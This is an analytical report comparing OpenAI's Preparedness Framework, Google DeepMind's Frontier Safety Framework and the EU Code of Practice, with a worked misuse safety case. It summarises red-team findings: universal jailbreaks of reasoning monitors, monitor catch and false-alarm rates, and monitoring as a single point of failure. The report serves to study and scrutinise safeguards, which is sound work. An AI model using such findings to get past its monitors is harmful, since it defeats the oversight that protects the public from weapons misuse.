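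*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or allow an action. It concludes that the framework demands no safety measure and allows the chief executive to override every recommendation. It is right about the power to override, but its broader conclusion rests partly on the framework being only a PDF, which is true of any company policy. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The law can hold OpenAI to its procedure, but under that procedure the chief executive makes the final decision, subject to the board.

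### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The marginal-risk clause in Section 4.3 of the framework allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could make the world more dangerous and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. To weaken its safeguards, the company must meet the conditions already described on overall risk, public acknowledgement and staying more protective than the rival, and must also share information to show that its safeguards remain stronger.

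If the rival has no safeguards, even a weak filter would satisfy the requirement to stay more protective. The condition on overall risk therefore matters most, and it becomes easier to meet as the rest of the industry becomes less careful.

Public acknowledgement is the best protection against abuse of the clause because it lets outsiders challenge OpenAI's reasoning. But OpenAI has to give it only when adjusting the level of safeguards it requires. The group considers the baseline risk from other models in every case, and OpenAI does not have to disclose how much that influenced a particular finding. OpenAI did not report using the clause for either of the launches described below.

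### What ChatGPT agent could do

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published at launch, explains why the company applied the High safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its previous models had already come close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to that threshold.

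The test results were mixed. SecureBio, which also advised Anthropic, asked the agent ten very hard questions that required thorough literature searches. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

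OpenAI worked with outside experts to map the steps an attacker would take to acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. It concluded, as Anthropic had, that the attacker would need to question the model persistently for weeks or months, so it concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks. It also planned for experts seeking help with known biological threats, although the High threshold concerns only novices.

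### The safeguards and their tests

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable help on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Two monitors checked all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier sent anything related to biology to a slower reasoning model, which decided whether it was safe to show the user. Staff and automated systems looked for suspicious accounts, and OpenAI could ban their owners or, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

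Based on these measures, OpenAI made claims of robustness, enforcement and access control. The access control claim concerned theft of a version of the model without refusals. It did not cover which customers could use the model, because OpenAI was still building its programme for vetted biologists.

Tests showed that each layer failed some of the time. Without the monitors, the trained model responded safely to 87.9 per cent of difficult prompts written by red-teamers with relevant doctorates. OpenAI had set the fast classifier to catch at least 95 per cent of biology content, and it caught 96 per cent. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8 per cent of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set, and OpenAI published no minimum for it.

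If the model and the reasoning monitor failed independently at these rates, about 2 per cent of the hard prompts would get past both (0.121 × 0.162). But OpenAI measured the two rates on different material, and a prompt that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the monitor. Tests of the whole system are therefore more informative than this estimate.

| Test | Result | What followed |
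|---|---|---|
| 16 experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds | OpenAI patched each of the 16 or decided on review that its policy allowed the content |
| FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, over 40 hours | Three partial vulnerabilities, which beat some layers but not all | OpenAI reported no specific fix |
| UK AISI, over four rounds | Seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent | OpenAI patched all seven and planned to share the updated system for further testing |
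| Quizzes for people without a background in biology | No large improvement in scores with the agent | OpenAI cited the result as evidence of low residual risk |
| Two days of red-team traffic sent to the enforcement staff | The system flagged every active red-teamer | Staff reviewed and banned the accounts |

These tests led to repairs before launch, but OpenAI published no UK AISI retest of the patched system. UK AISI had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including the text of OpenAI's policy and the monitors' written reasoning, so the seven attacks do not show how easily a terrorist could find one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had early access, but OpenAI reported no findings from CAISI.

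The result for the 16 serious submissions is harder to interpret, because OpenAI did not disclose how many it patched and how many it reclassified as allowed. If content can exceed the risk thresholds and still be permissible, the thresholds and the policy are inconsistent. FAR.AI found the agent more resilient than other models it had put through comparable tests, but warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

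The novice test provides the weakest support for OpenAI's conclusion. Participants took 60-minute quizzes on producing abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax, once with ordinary search tools and once with the agent available. Average scores on abrin were 44.7 per cent without the agent and 50.5 per cent with it. On anthrax they were 37.8 and 36.9 per cent. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, and the results are reasonable evidence against one, but they do not rule out a moderate effect. If the two sets of abrin scores are treated as independent, their confidence intervals allow a gain of nearly 15 percentage points.

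OpenAI later relied on this test to argue that users would gain little by asking for harmful information a piece at a time across sessions. But the test was an hour-long quiz, so it provides little evidence about the attacker in OpenAI's own threat model, who persists for weeks or months.

### Why OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable

OpenAI acknowledged that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after the launch. It considered this risk sufficiently minimised mainly because such jailbreaks would be difficult to discover, it might ban users who sought dangerous biological information, and it expected to find and fix publicly known jailbreaks through its bounty and repair programmes. It also named four smaller risks, including that forbidden information might appear briefly while the agent was working, even if the monitor then blocked the final answer.

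These are sensible reasons, but OpenAI published no figures for how long a jailbreak would survive, how many attackers the company would catch or how likely severe harm still was. The advisory group had an internal Safeguards Report with more detail, some of which might have helped attackers if published. Outsiders saw only a summary, which gave no account of any disagreement in the group.

The agent's security was also hard to check. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary written the week after the release, an independent analyst wanted OpenAI to say whether it claimed to have its High security controls in place. The analyst added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim.

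### GPT-5.3-Codex and unrepaired jailbreaks

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) again describes the decision as precautionary. The model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests. In one test, a set of simulated networks, it completed 80 per cent of the scenarios, while its predecessor completed 53 per cent. But OpenAI considered passing necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a well-protected target.

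The safeguards resembled those for ChatGPT agent, with refusal training, two monitors and action against accounts. The main difference was in access. Logged-in users got the advanced capabilities by default, because security professionals need many of the same techniques as criminals. Users who often used these capabilities for high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep access. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors also sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model.

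Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the reasoning monitor, using earlier models. They found six that worked on all six test requests and 14 that worked on at least four. In another 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. OpenAI judged the jailbreaks "not blocking", meaning they need not delay the launch, and decided to remedy them later.

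UK AISI needed only about 10 hours to develop a single-message universal jailbreak. With up to 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 77.8 per cent of a test set supplied by OpenAI. In normal use, that many retries would give the monitors many chances to flag the account. Even so, the result weakens one of OpenAI's reasons for finding the risk sufficiently minimised, which was again that universal jailbreaks would be hard to discover.

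OpenAI patched all seven of UK AISI's universal attacks before launching ChatGPT agent, but launched GPT-5.3-Codex with known universal jailbreaks not yet fixed. The difference may be justified, because OpenAI's cyber threat model concerns long campaigns in which an attacker would have to avoid detection repeatedly. Strict blocking would also hinder the people who repair vulnerabilities. The red-teamers attacked only one component, and other layers might have stopped them. But OpenAI did not explain how many jailbreaks, or what kind, would have delayed the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex.

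The monitor also produced many false alarms. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 88.8 per cent of the model's risky responses, but only 24.1 per cent of the responses it flagged were risky. OpenAI listed this as a residual risk because many false alarms could delay the discovery of a real attacker.

### The missing misalignment safeguards

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and had therefore broken California's AI safety law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the company was confident it had complied.

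OpenAI argued that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The framework's description of the risk includes the words "in conjunction with", which gives OpenAI's reading some support. But the list of required safeguards beside that description contains no such condition, so the watchdog has the better reading on this point.

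OpenAI's argument also depended on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards.

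OpenAI had promised clearer wording in a future version of the framework, and by August it was rewriting the framework. In September it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the higher Critical threshold for the first time.

### Whether the standard limits the judgement

Critics can argue that "sufficiently minimize" means only that the advisory group is satisfied. The framework's appendix does little to refute them, since it says OpenAI can show that risk is sufficiently minimized by showing that its safeguards "sufficiently" address every plausible known path to harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. Version 2 added steps, reports and thresholds for individual safeguards, but OpenAI chooses those thresholds itself and publishes few of them. *AI companies are testing the limits of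 their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog The Midas Project, criticized companies for writing the standards they are graded against.

The best defense of the procedure is that it restricts what the group can reasonably conclude, even without a numerical limit on risk. Staff have to name each path to harm and test the safeguards against it, and for ChatGPT agent this exposed faults that OpenAI then fixed. The company also has to publish its reasons, so outsiders can check them against the evidence, as with the claim that jailbreaks are hard to find. A numerical limit would give false precision as long as nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack. Broad standards can also work well in law, as "reasonably practicable" has for British safety regulators.

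That reply is persuasive about the need for judgement, but in British law a court independent of the employer gave "reasonably practicable" its accepted meaning, and its reasons bound later cases. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive or a designee appoints the group and can reject its advice, and earlier findings don't bind later ones. OpenAI judged six universal jailbreaks of its monitor acceptable for GPT-5.3-Codex, but outsiders can't know how many it would have considered too many. It could make the standard more definite, without estimating the total risk, by publishing before each round of red-teaming which results would stop a launch.

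## Google DeepMind and the EU Code of Practice: "acceptable" risk

Google DeepMind and the European Union both use the word "acceptable" for the risk that may remain when a developer releases a model. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses it in its Frontier Safety Framework, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The EU uses it in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, voluntary commitments that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Google has signed the Code, so both documents apply to its Gemini models. The framework lets Google decide what is acceptable when it assesses each model. Google also chooses the standard under the Code, but must write that standard down in advance and justify the result to a regulator.

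### From inherent risk to acceptance

Google DeepMind built its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the definitions of the two levels are worded almost identically. A researcher at GovAI complained in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice.

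Once staff have identified the risks a model might pose, they take four steps:

1. They assess the inherent risk, which is the risk the model would pose without safeguards. They test it for the abilities an attacker would need. An alert threshold, set slightly below each critical level, warns them that a model may soon reach that level.
2. They add mitigations, such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks.
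3. They assess the residual risk by attacking those mitigations and modelling the threats. For a model at a critical level, they must also write a safety case.
4. They determine whether the residual risk is acceptable.

For many models, the assessment ends at the first step. If a model has reached none of the capability levels, Google deems its risk acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. In these cases, Google's choice of capability levels determines whether the risk is acceptable, and nobody has to decide how much residual risk is too much.

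If a model has reached a capability level for misuse, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level" before releasing it externally. Google gives no figure for what is acceptable. It can keep developing the model and using it internally without meeting this condition, on the grounds that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff.

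A separate condition covers the security of the model's weights. Google recommends a level of protection for each critical level, but it can accept weaker protection that it considers adequate, for example because similar models are no better protected. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

### The factors that count

Google lists several factors that its assessors "could take into account" when they judge residual risk. One is how well the safeguards work, as shown by refusal rates and jailbreaking attempts. Others are how likely people are to misuse the model or get around its safeguards, and whether its abilities might improve after the assessment. The other three factors concern the world outside the model, and each can make weaker safeguards acceptable.

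One is the scale of the deployment. A private release to a few organisations gives fewer people the chance to misuse the model, and Google can watch them more closely. This is a sound reason to accept more uncertainty, as long as somebody reassesses the risk before the release grows.

Google also considers the record of past incidents. If data suggest that few people try to misuse models at a given level, it reasons that its safeguards can be weaker. This works well for common harms such as fraud, but a clean record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If attacks happened at random at an average rate of one a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in three years. The record is even shorter for a model with a new ability.

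The most contentious factor is other developers' models. If a rival's public model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google considers its own release less likely to increase the risk materially. But Google defines its capability levels for misuse by comparison with a world that has no generative AI. A model can therefore reach a critical level by that comparison and still be judged acceptable because a rival's model is just as dangerous. Unlike OpenAI, which must announce when it uses its marginal-risk clause, Google does not have to announce that it has relied on this reasoning.

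The framework does not weight or rank these factors. Google relies on proportionality, which it calls central to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced the risk enough. In its security recommendations, Google advises against the higher levels of protection for models that could greatly assist cyber attacks, because defenders may adapt and the harm to innovation is probably not justified. For models that could replace whole teams of AI researchers, it recommends exceptional security despite the downsides. Proportionality can evidently favour stronger security, but Google publishes no estimate of the downsides or the risks in either case, so outsiders can't tell how close either decision was.

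Google admits that its assessments are partly subjective, and the more a decision depends on judgement, the more it matters who makes it.

### "The appropriate governance function"

Google identifies the decision-maker only as "the appropriate governance function". This function must find the residual risk acceptable before Google can externally release a model that has reached a capability level. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. The GovAI researcher pointed out that it does not explain who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

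The previous year's description was no more precise. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) promised that "the appropriate corporate governance body" would review each safety case, and that a model would become generally available only with that body's approval. Version 3.1 improves on this by extending the review from general availability to external deployments of all sizes. But outsiders know less about the decision than they do at OpenAI or Anthropic, where the policies at least name the officers responsible.

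A footnote lets Google skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. The governance function must first find that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a capability level. This is sensible in principle, because early testers help to find faults and the function is supposed to assume that the model may be dangerous. But Google sets no maximum number of testers. It also expects a safety case if the model has reached a critical level, although the skipped assessment is the usual way to find that out.

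### Gemini 3 Pro: acceptable at the first step

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, under version 3.0 of the framework. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model reached no critical level, so Google deemed it acceptable for deployment. The model came closest in cybersecurity, where it passed the alert threshold.

Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years to work out what an AI system would have to do to make attacks much cheaper. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated the cost of every phase, from reconnaissance to the final objective, and Google estimated how much of each phase AI could automate. Google then gave Gemini 3 Pro two sets of hacking challenges. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set, but completed none of the 13 in the newer set from start to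 finish.

These results support Google's conclusion that the model was below the critical level, though they don't show by how much. The critical level is "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, and Google does not say in the report's summary how many of the 13 challenges a model would have to solve to reach it. Google asked only one or two specialists about each attack, so the cost estimates could depend heavily on whom it chose.

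Google said it would keep applying mitigations for cyber misuse as a precaution, and that it believed they substantially reduced the risk. But because the model had not reached the critical level, Google did not need to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

The biology results raise a different problem. Google initially could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Further analysis convinced Google that the model had not, but Deep Think had still passed the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning experiments and about as well on a test of solving virology laboratory problems. Yet Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold, because version 3.0 of the framework had changed how it assessed risk.

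Google said the new method was better calibrated to real-world harm because it considered the extra harm a model might cause as well as its abilities. Google DeepMind (2025) had likewise said it was sharpening its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest governance. Google may be right, because a model can know a lot of biology without helping a novice build anything. But when a company changes both the model and the test, readers cannot tell how much of a reassuring result comes from each. Google could have resolved this by reporting how Gemini 3 Pro would have done under the old method.

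Outside testers broadly agreed with Google. One exercise found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users but was of little help, and sometimes harmful, to those with less training. Other evaluators rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Google considered this consistent with its own finding that the model offered no significant uplift. The testers examined a similar earlier version of the model, and Google did not name them when reporting these results.

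Google also said that it includes a safety margin when deciding whether a model has reached a critical level, and that it applies mitigations if it cannot rule this out, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger this rule, and apparently neither did the next model in the series, Gemini 3.1 Pro. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that the model reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

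### Gemini 4 Argon: thresholds Google could not rule out

Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding the model from the public for now and releasing it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. The experts gained access through Google's Fairwind Program. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported that the company planned to use their feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards before expanding access. Google gave no date for a general release.

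In October Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses the model against critical and tracked levels and covers trusted access and independent testing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the report's length of 217 pages. He noted that Google, in its summary, could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Google had relied on the first step for Gemini 3 Pro, but it could not do so for these thresholds, so the case for release had to depend on the safeguards and the limits on access.

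Mowshowitz found this case hard to check. He often could not tell what a score meant, and he objected that Google switched between older models when comparing them with Argon, so that Argon always came out ahead. Google reported in its shorter model card that the red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which did not reassure him. The phrase is informative only to readers who know what the thresholds were and why passing them made the risk acceptable.

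### What a developer must promise under the Code

The EU's Code covers the same decision in its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", a legal category meant for the most capable ones. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

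A developer that signs the Code must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. For each one, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities. It must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method ensures that the risk is acceptable. The developer puts all this in its own framework, which it must confirm at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

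The tiers must include at least one that the model has not reached. This could soon matter for Google, because version 3.1 has only one critical level for cyber attacks. If a Gemini model reached it, Google would have to define a higher one to comply with the Code.

The developer must also include a safety margin that allows for limits in the tests, improvements in the model after the assessment, and the chance that attackers will defeat the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the developer must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, strengthen the safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

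| Question | Google DeepMind's framework | The EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines acceptable risk? | Google, using a list of possible factors | The developer, using criteria it has justified in advance |
| Which activities does the rule cover? | For misuse, mainly external release | Development, release and use |
| Can a rival's weaker safeguards help to justify release? | Yes | The acceptance rules do not mention them |
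| Who decides? | "The appropriate governance function" | The developer, which must define who is responsible |
| Who can see the full reasoning? | Google | Google and the EU's AI Office |

The Code does let a developer skip parts of the process if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer must know the reference model in detail, and that model must normally have passed a full assessment, although models already on the market when the Code appeared can also qualify. Under Google's framework, by contrast, a rival's model helps to justify a release when the rival's safeguards are poor.

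Both documents appeal to proportionality. In the Code, this means that efforts to assess and mitigate a risk should match the size of the risk, and the preamble adds the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Google, by contrast, describes proportionality as a way of "balancing safety with innovation". A doubtful case should therefore be harder to approve under the Code, though the Code doesn't specify how much harder.

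### The file, the people and the outside evaluators

Before putting a model on the market, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why it finds the risks acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also describe how it made the decision and whether anyone outside the company influenced it.

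The most useful requirement may be that the developer list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For a chatbot, one might be a public jailbreak that works for more than a week. If that happened, the developer would have to update the report. Even without such an event, it must normally send a new report every six months for its most capable models.

The AI Office also receives at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so its staff can examine more than the scores. It gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The developer can submit the full version up to 15 working days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, but must still submit the justification on time. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or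 reduce the risks.

The Code is more specific about responsibility than Google's framework. It separates responsibility for managing a risk, monitoring it, checking the company's work and overseeing the whole process. A developer can satisfy this part of the Code by, among other things, assigning the monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. Google may have explained its arrangements to the AI Office in more detail than it has to the public. But the Code does not require a developer to record dissent, and it mentions openness to challenge only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

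The Code also requires outsiders with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer to evaluate the model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions. A developer can do without outsiders if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator. In its report, the developer has to justify using either exemption.

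After the release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. This access lets evaluators measure what the model can do separately from how well the safeguards contain it. The developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. The evaluators advise and publish, but the developer still makes the decision.

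### What the Commission can demand

A developer can decline to sign the Code, but it must then find another way to show the Commission that it complies with the AI Act. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025. The Commission said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories still implementing their commitments as acting in good faith.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to provide access, including to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

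A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, so the court could eventually help define acceptable systemic risk, as the Court of Appeal did for "reasonably practicable" in Britain.

A ruling on what counts as "acceptable" is probably still some way off, because formal proceedings against large companies tend to take years and the enforcement powers date only from August 2026. Less formal pressure may come sooner, but the Act protects the confidentiality of what developers send to the AI Office, so much of it could happen out of public view. Staffing may also limit enforcement. When the Code appeared, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

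### Two reviewers with the same evidence

Suppose two careful reviewers receive the same file on the example chatbot. Both accept the earlier estimate that it would add 0.036 attacks a year with its safeguards. They also agree that a rival offers an equally capable chatbot whose safeguards stop only half of would-be attackers.

Under Google's framework, one reviewer could reason that anyone able to defeat the strong safeguards could also defeat the rival's weak ones, so the release adds almost no risk. The other could ignore the rival, since the framework only says that assessors "could" consider it, and conclude that the release adds one attack every 28 years. Both would have followed the framework. Even if they agreed on a figure, they would have no limit to compare it with.

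The Code would bring two reviewers closer to agreement. Both would have the developer's criteria, and with measurable tiers they should usually agree on whether the model had reached one. But the developer may describe its risk estimate in words such as "moderate", which the reviewers can easily interpret differently. METR has published a template framework drawn mainly from the Code, with placeholders for each developer to complete.

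A numerical limit would help, but it would not remove the disagreement, because the Code requires an "appropriate" safety margin without giving its size. Suppose the developer had set the limit at 0.1 attacks a year, again an invented figure. If one reviewer doubled the estimate to allow for error, the result would be 0.072, and the chatbot would pass. If the other multiplied it by ten, because nobody really knows how many people would attempt an attack, the result would be 0.36, and the chatbot would fail.

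The two reviewers would at least be arguing about the size of the margin, which the developer must justify in its Model Report. A reviewer at the AI Office could also reject the limit itself, because the developer must explain why its criteria make the risk acceptable. Google's framework gives a reviewer no comparable way to challenge the standard, and the public cannot know whether anyone inside the company has tried to challenge it.

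## A worked safety case for misuse safeguards

The two reviewers of the example chatbot started from an agreed estimate of its risk. In practice, someone has to produce that estimate from red-team results, and both Google's framework and the EU Code leave the method to the developer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through one method from start to finish for a hypothetical developer, and a real company could adapt the procedure. Three of the paper's six authors were at UK AISI.

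The developer has to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected large-scale harm. It knows the assistant would be dangerous without them, so its argument has to rest on the safeguards. If the model were safe without safeguards, the developer could make the simpler argument that it lacks the skills to do serious harm. Google DeepMind calls this an inability safety case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), and it reasoned this way about Gemini 3 Pro.

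### Measuring the attacker's effort

Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps needed to cause harm. They keep these requests from the team building the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers from the guarded assistant. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent defeating the safeguards.

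The attacker in the paper is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer hires red-teamers who are better at jailbreaking than this novice, pays them bonuses for success and gives them no shares in the company. They can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on the dark web. They also learn the score of each answer they submit, which a novice would not. These conditions should make the measured effort lower than a real novice's, so that any error overstates the risk.

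Some safeguards, such as account bans, are hard to test this way because repeatedly banning red-teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer therefore only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust the result to account for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

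The developer also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a fresh jailbreak could run through the whole list of requests before the next update. The paper assumes that a novice could use only about three answers a day, because the rest of the plot takes time. In the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. This is reasonable if the experts are right about the three answers. But if a novice could collect 30 answers in one day and use them later, the test would overstate the protection.

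### From effort to harm

The next step is an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. It measures everything in time. An assistant without safeguards saves a novice time, the safeguards reduce that saving, and each novice eventually gives up. The developer needs seven inputs for the model.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts a year | Threat experts |
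| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Threat experts |
| f(t) | How attackers differ in the time they will spend | Threat experts |
| p₀(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Threat experts |
| p₁(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per day to the unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using the same tests |
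| E(r) | Time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red-teaming |

The expected harm per year in any scenario is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

For each length of time, the developer multiplies the chance of success by the share of attackers who would spend that long. It adds up the results, then multiplies the total by the number of attempts and the damage from each success. Using p₀ gives R₀, the harm expected without the assistant. (The paper prints p₁ in that formula, evidently by mistake.) Using p₂, the chance of success with the guarded assistant, gives R₂, and the uplift is R₂ − R₀.

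The developer does not measure p₂ directly. It takes the curve for the unguarded assistant and delays it by the time that red-teamers needed:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Suppose an attack requires 90 requests. A novice who makes three a day needs 30 days with the unguarded assistant. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. In the model, the safeguards reduce harm because anyone who would give up after six weeks no longer gets that far.

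As printed, the equation can make a safeguarded assistant look safer than no assistant. If the safeguards cause enough delay, p₂ falls below p₀, which implies that a novice would keep trying the assistant even when a library would be quicker. A careful developer would assume that attackers choose whichever route gives them the better chance of success.

### The threshold and the months after release

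The developer compares the uplift with a risk threshold in the same units, such as deaths or dollars a year. Company policies usually describe risk in words, so someone first has to turn a word such as "high" into a number. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the guarded model should be about as risky as an unguarded model at some lower level of capability, but they give no figure for that risk.

If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer can release the assistant. Many more people can look for weaknesses after the release, so red-teamers keep attacking the assistant, sometimes for months at a time, and watch for jailbreaks that other people publish or sell. If the developer predicts that the risk will cross the threshold, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

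To check whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Attackers began at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak gave all of them full help. The risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans.

That result offers limited reassurance. The paper calls the one-month limit arbitrary, and the three months depend on the example settings. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not lead more people to attempt an attack, although a widely publicised one might well. The paper leaves open how to handle attacks that take only a few days, for which a month would be far too slow.

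The developer then sets out the whole argument as a series of claims. The first is that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route. The second is that the tests and the promised responses keep that risk below the threshold. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place as long as the assistant is available. This last claim rests mainly on the developer's own commitments, which may change, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

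### An invented example

The example chatbot shows how much depends on attackers' persistence. As before, 200 people a year attempt an attack, and full help raises each one's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 per cent. This time the safeguards stop 95 per cent of them, who fall back on their unaided chance, while 5 per cent persist and get full help. All these figures are invented. If each successful attack counts as one unit of damage, the expected number of successes a year is:

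- with no assistant, 200 × 0.001 = 0.2
- with the unguarded assistant, 200 × 0.01 = 2
- with the guarded assistant, 190 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.29

The unguarded assistant adds 1.8 attacks a year, and the guarded one adds 0.09. The result is directly proportional to the share of attackers who persist.

| Share who persist | Added attacks a year | One added attack every |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.018 | 56 years |
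| 2% | 0.036 | 28 years |
| 5% | 0.09 | 11 years |
| 10% | 0.18 | 5 to 6 years |
| 20% | 0.36 | 3 years |

This example applies an average chance of success to the persistent attackers, while the paper's equation calculates the chance separately for each length of time. The difference matters because the people who persist longest probably also have the most time for the rest of the plot, so their chance of success should be higher than average. If the ten persistent attackers had a 3 per cent chance with help and 0.3 per cent without it, they would add 0.27 attacks a year, three times as many as in the example.

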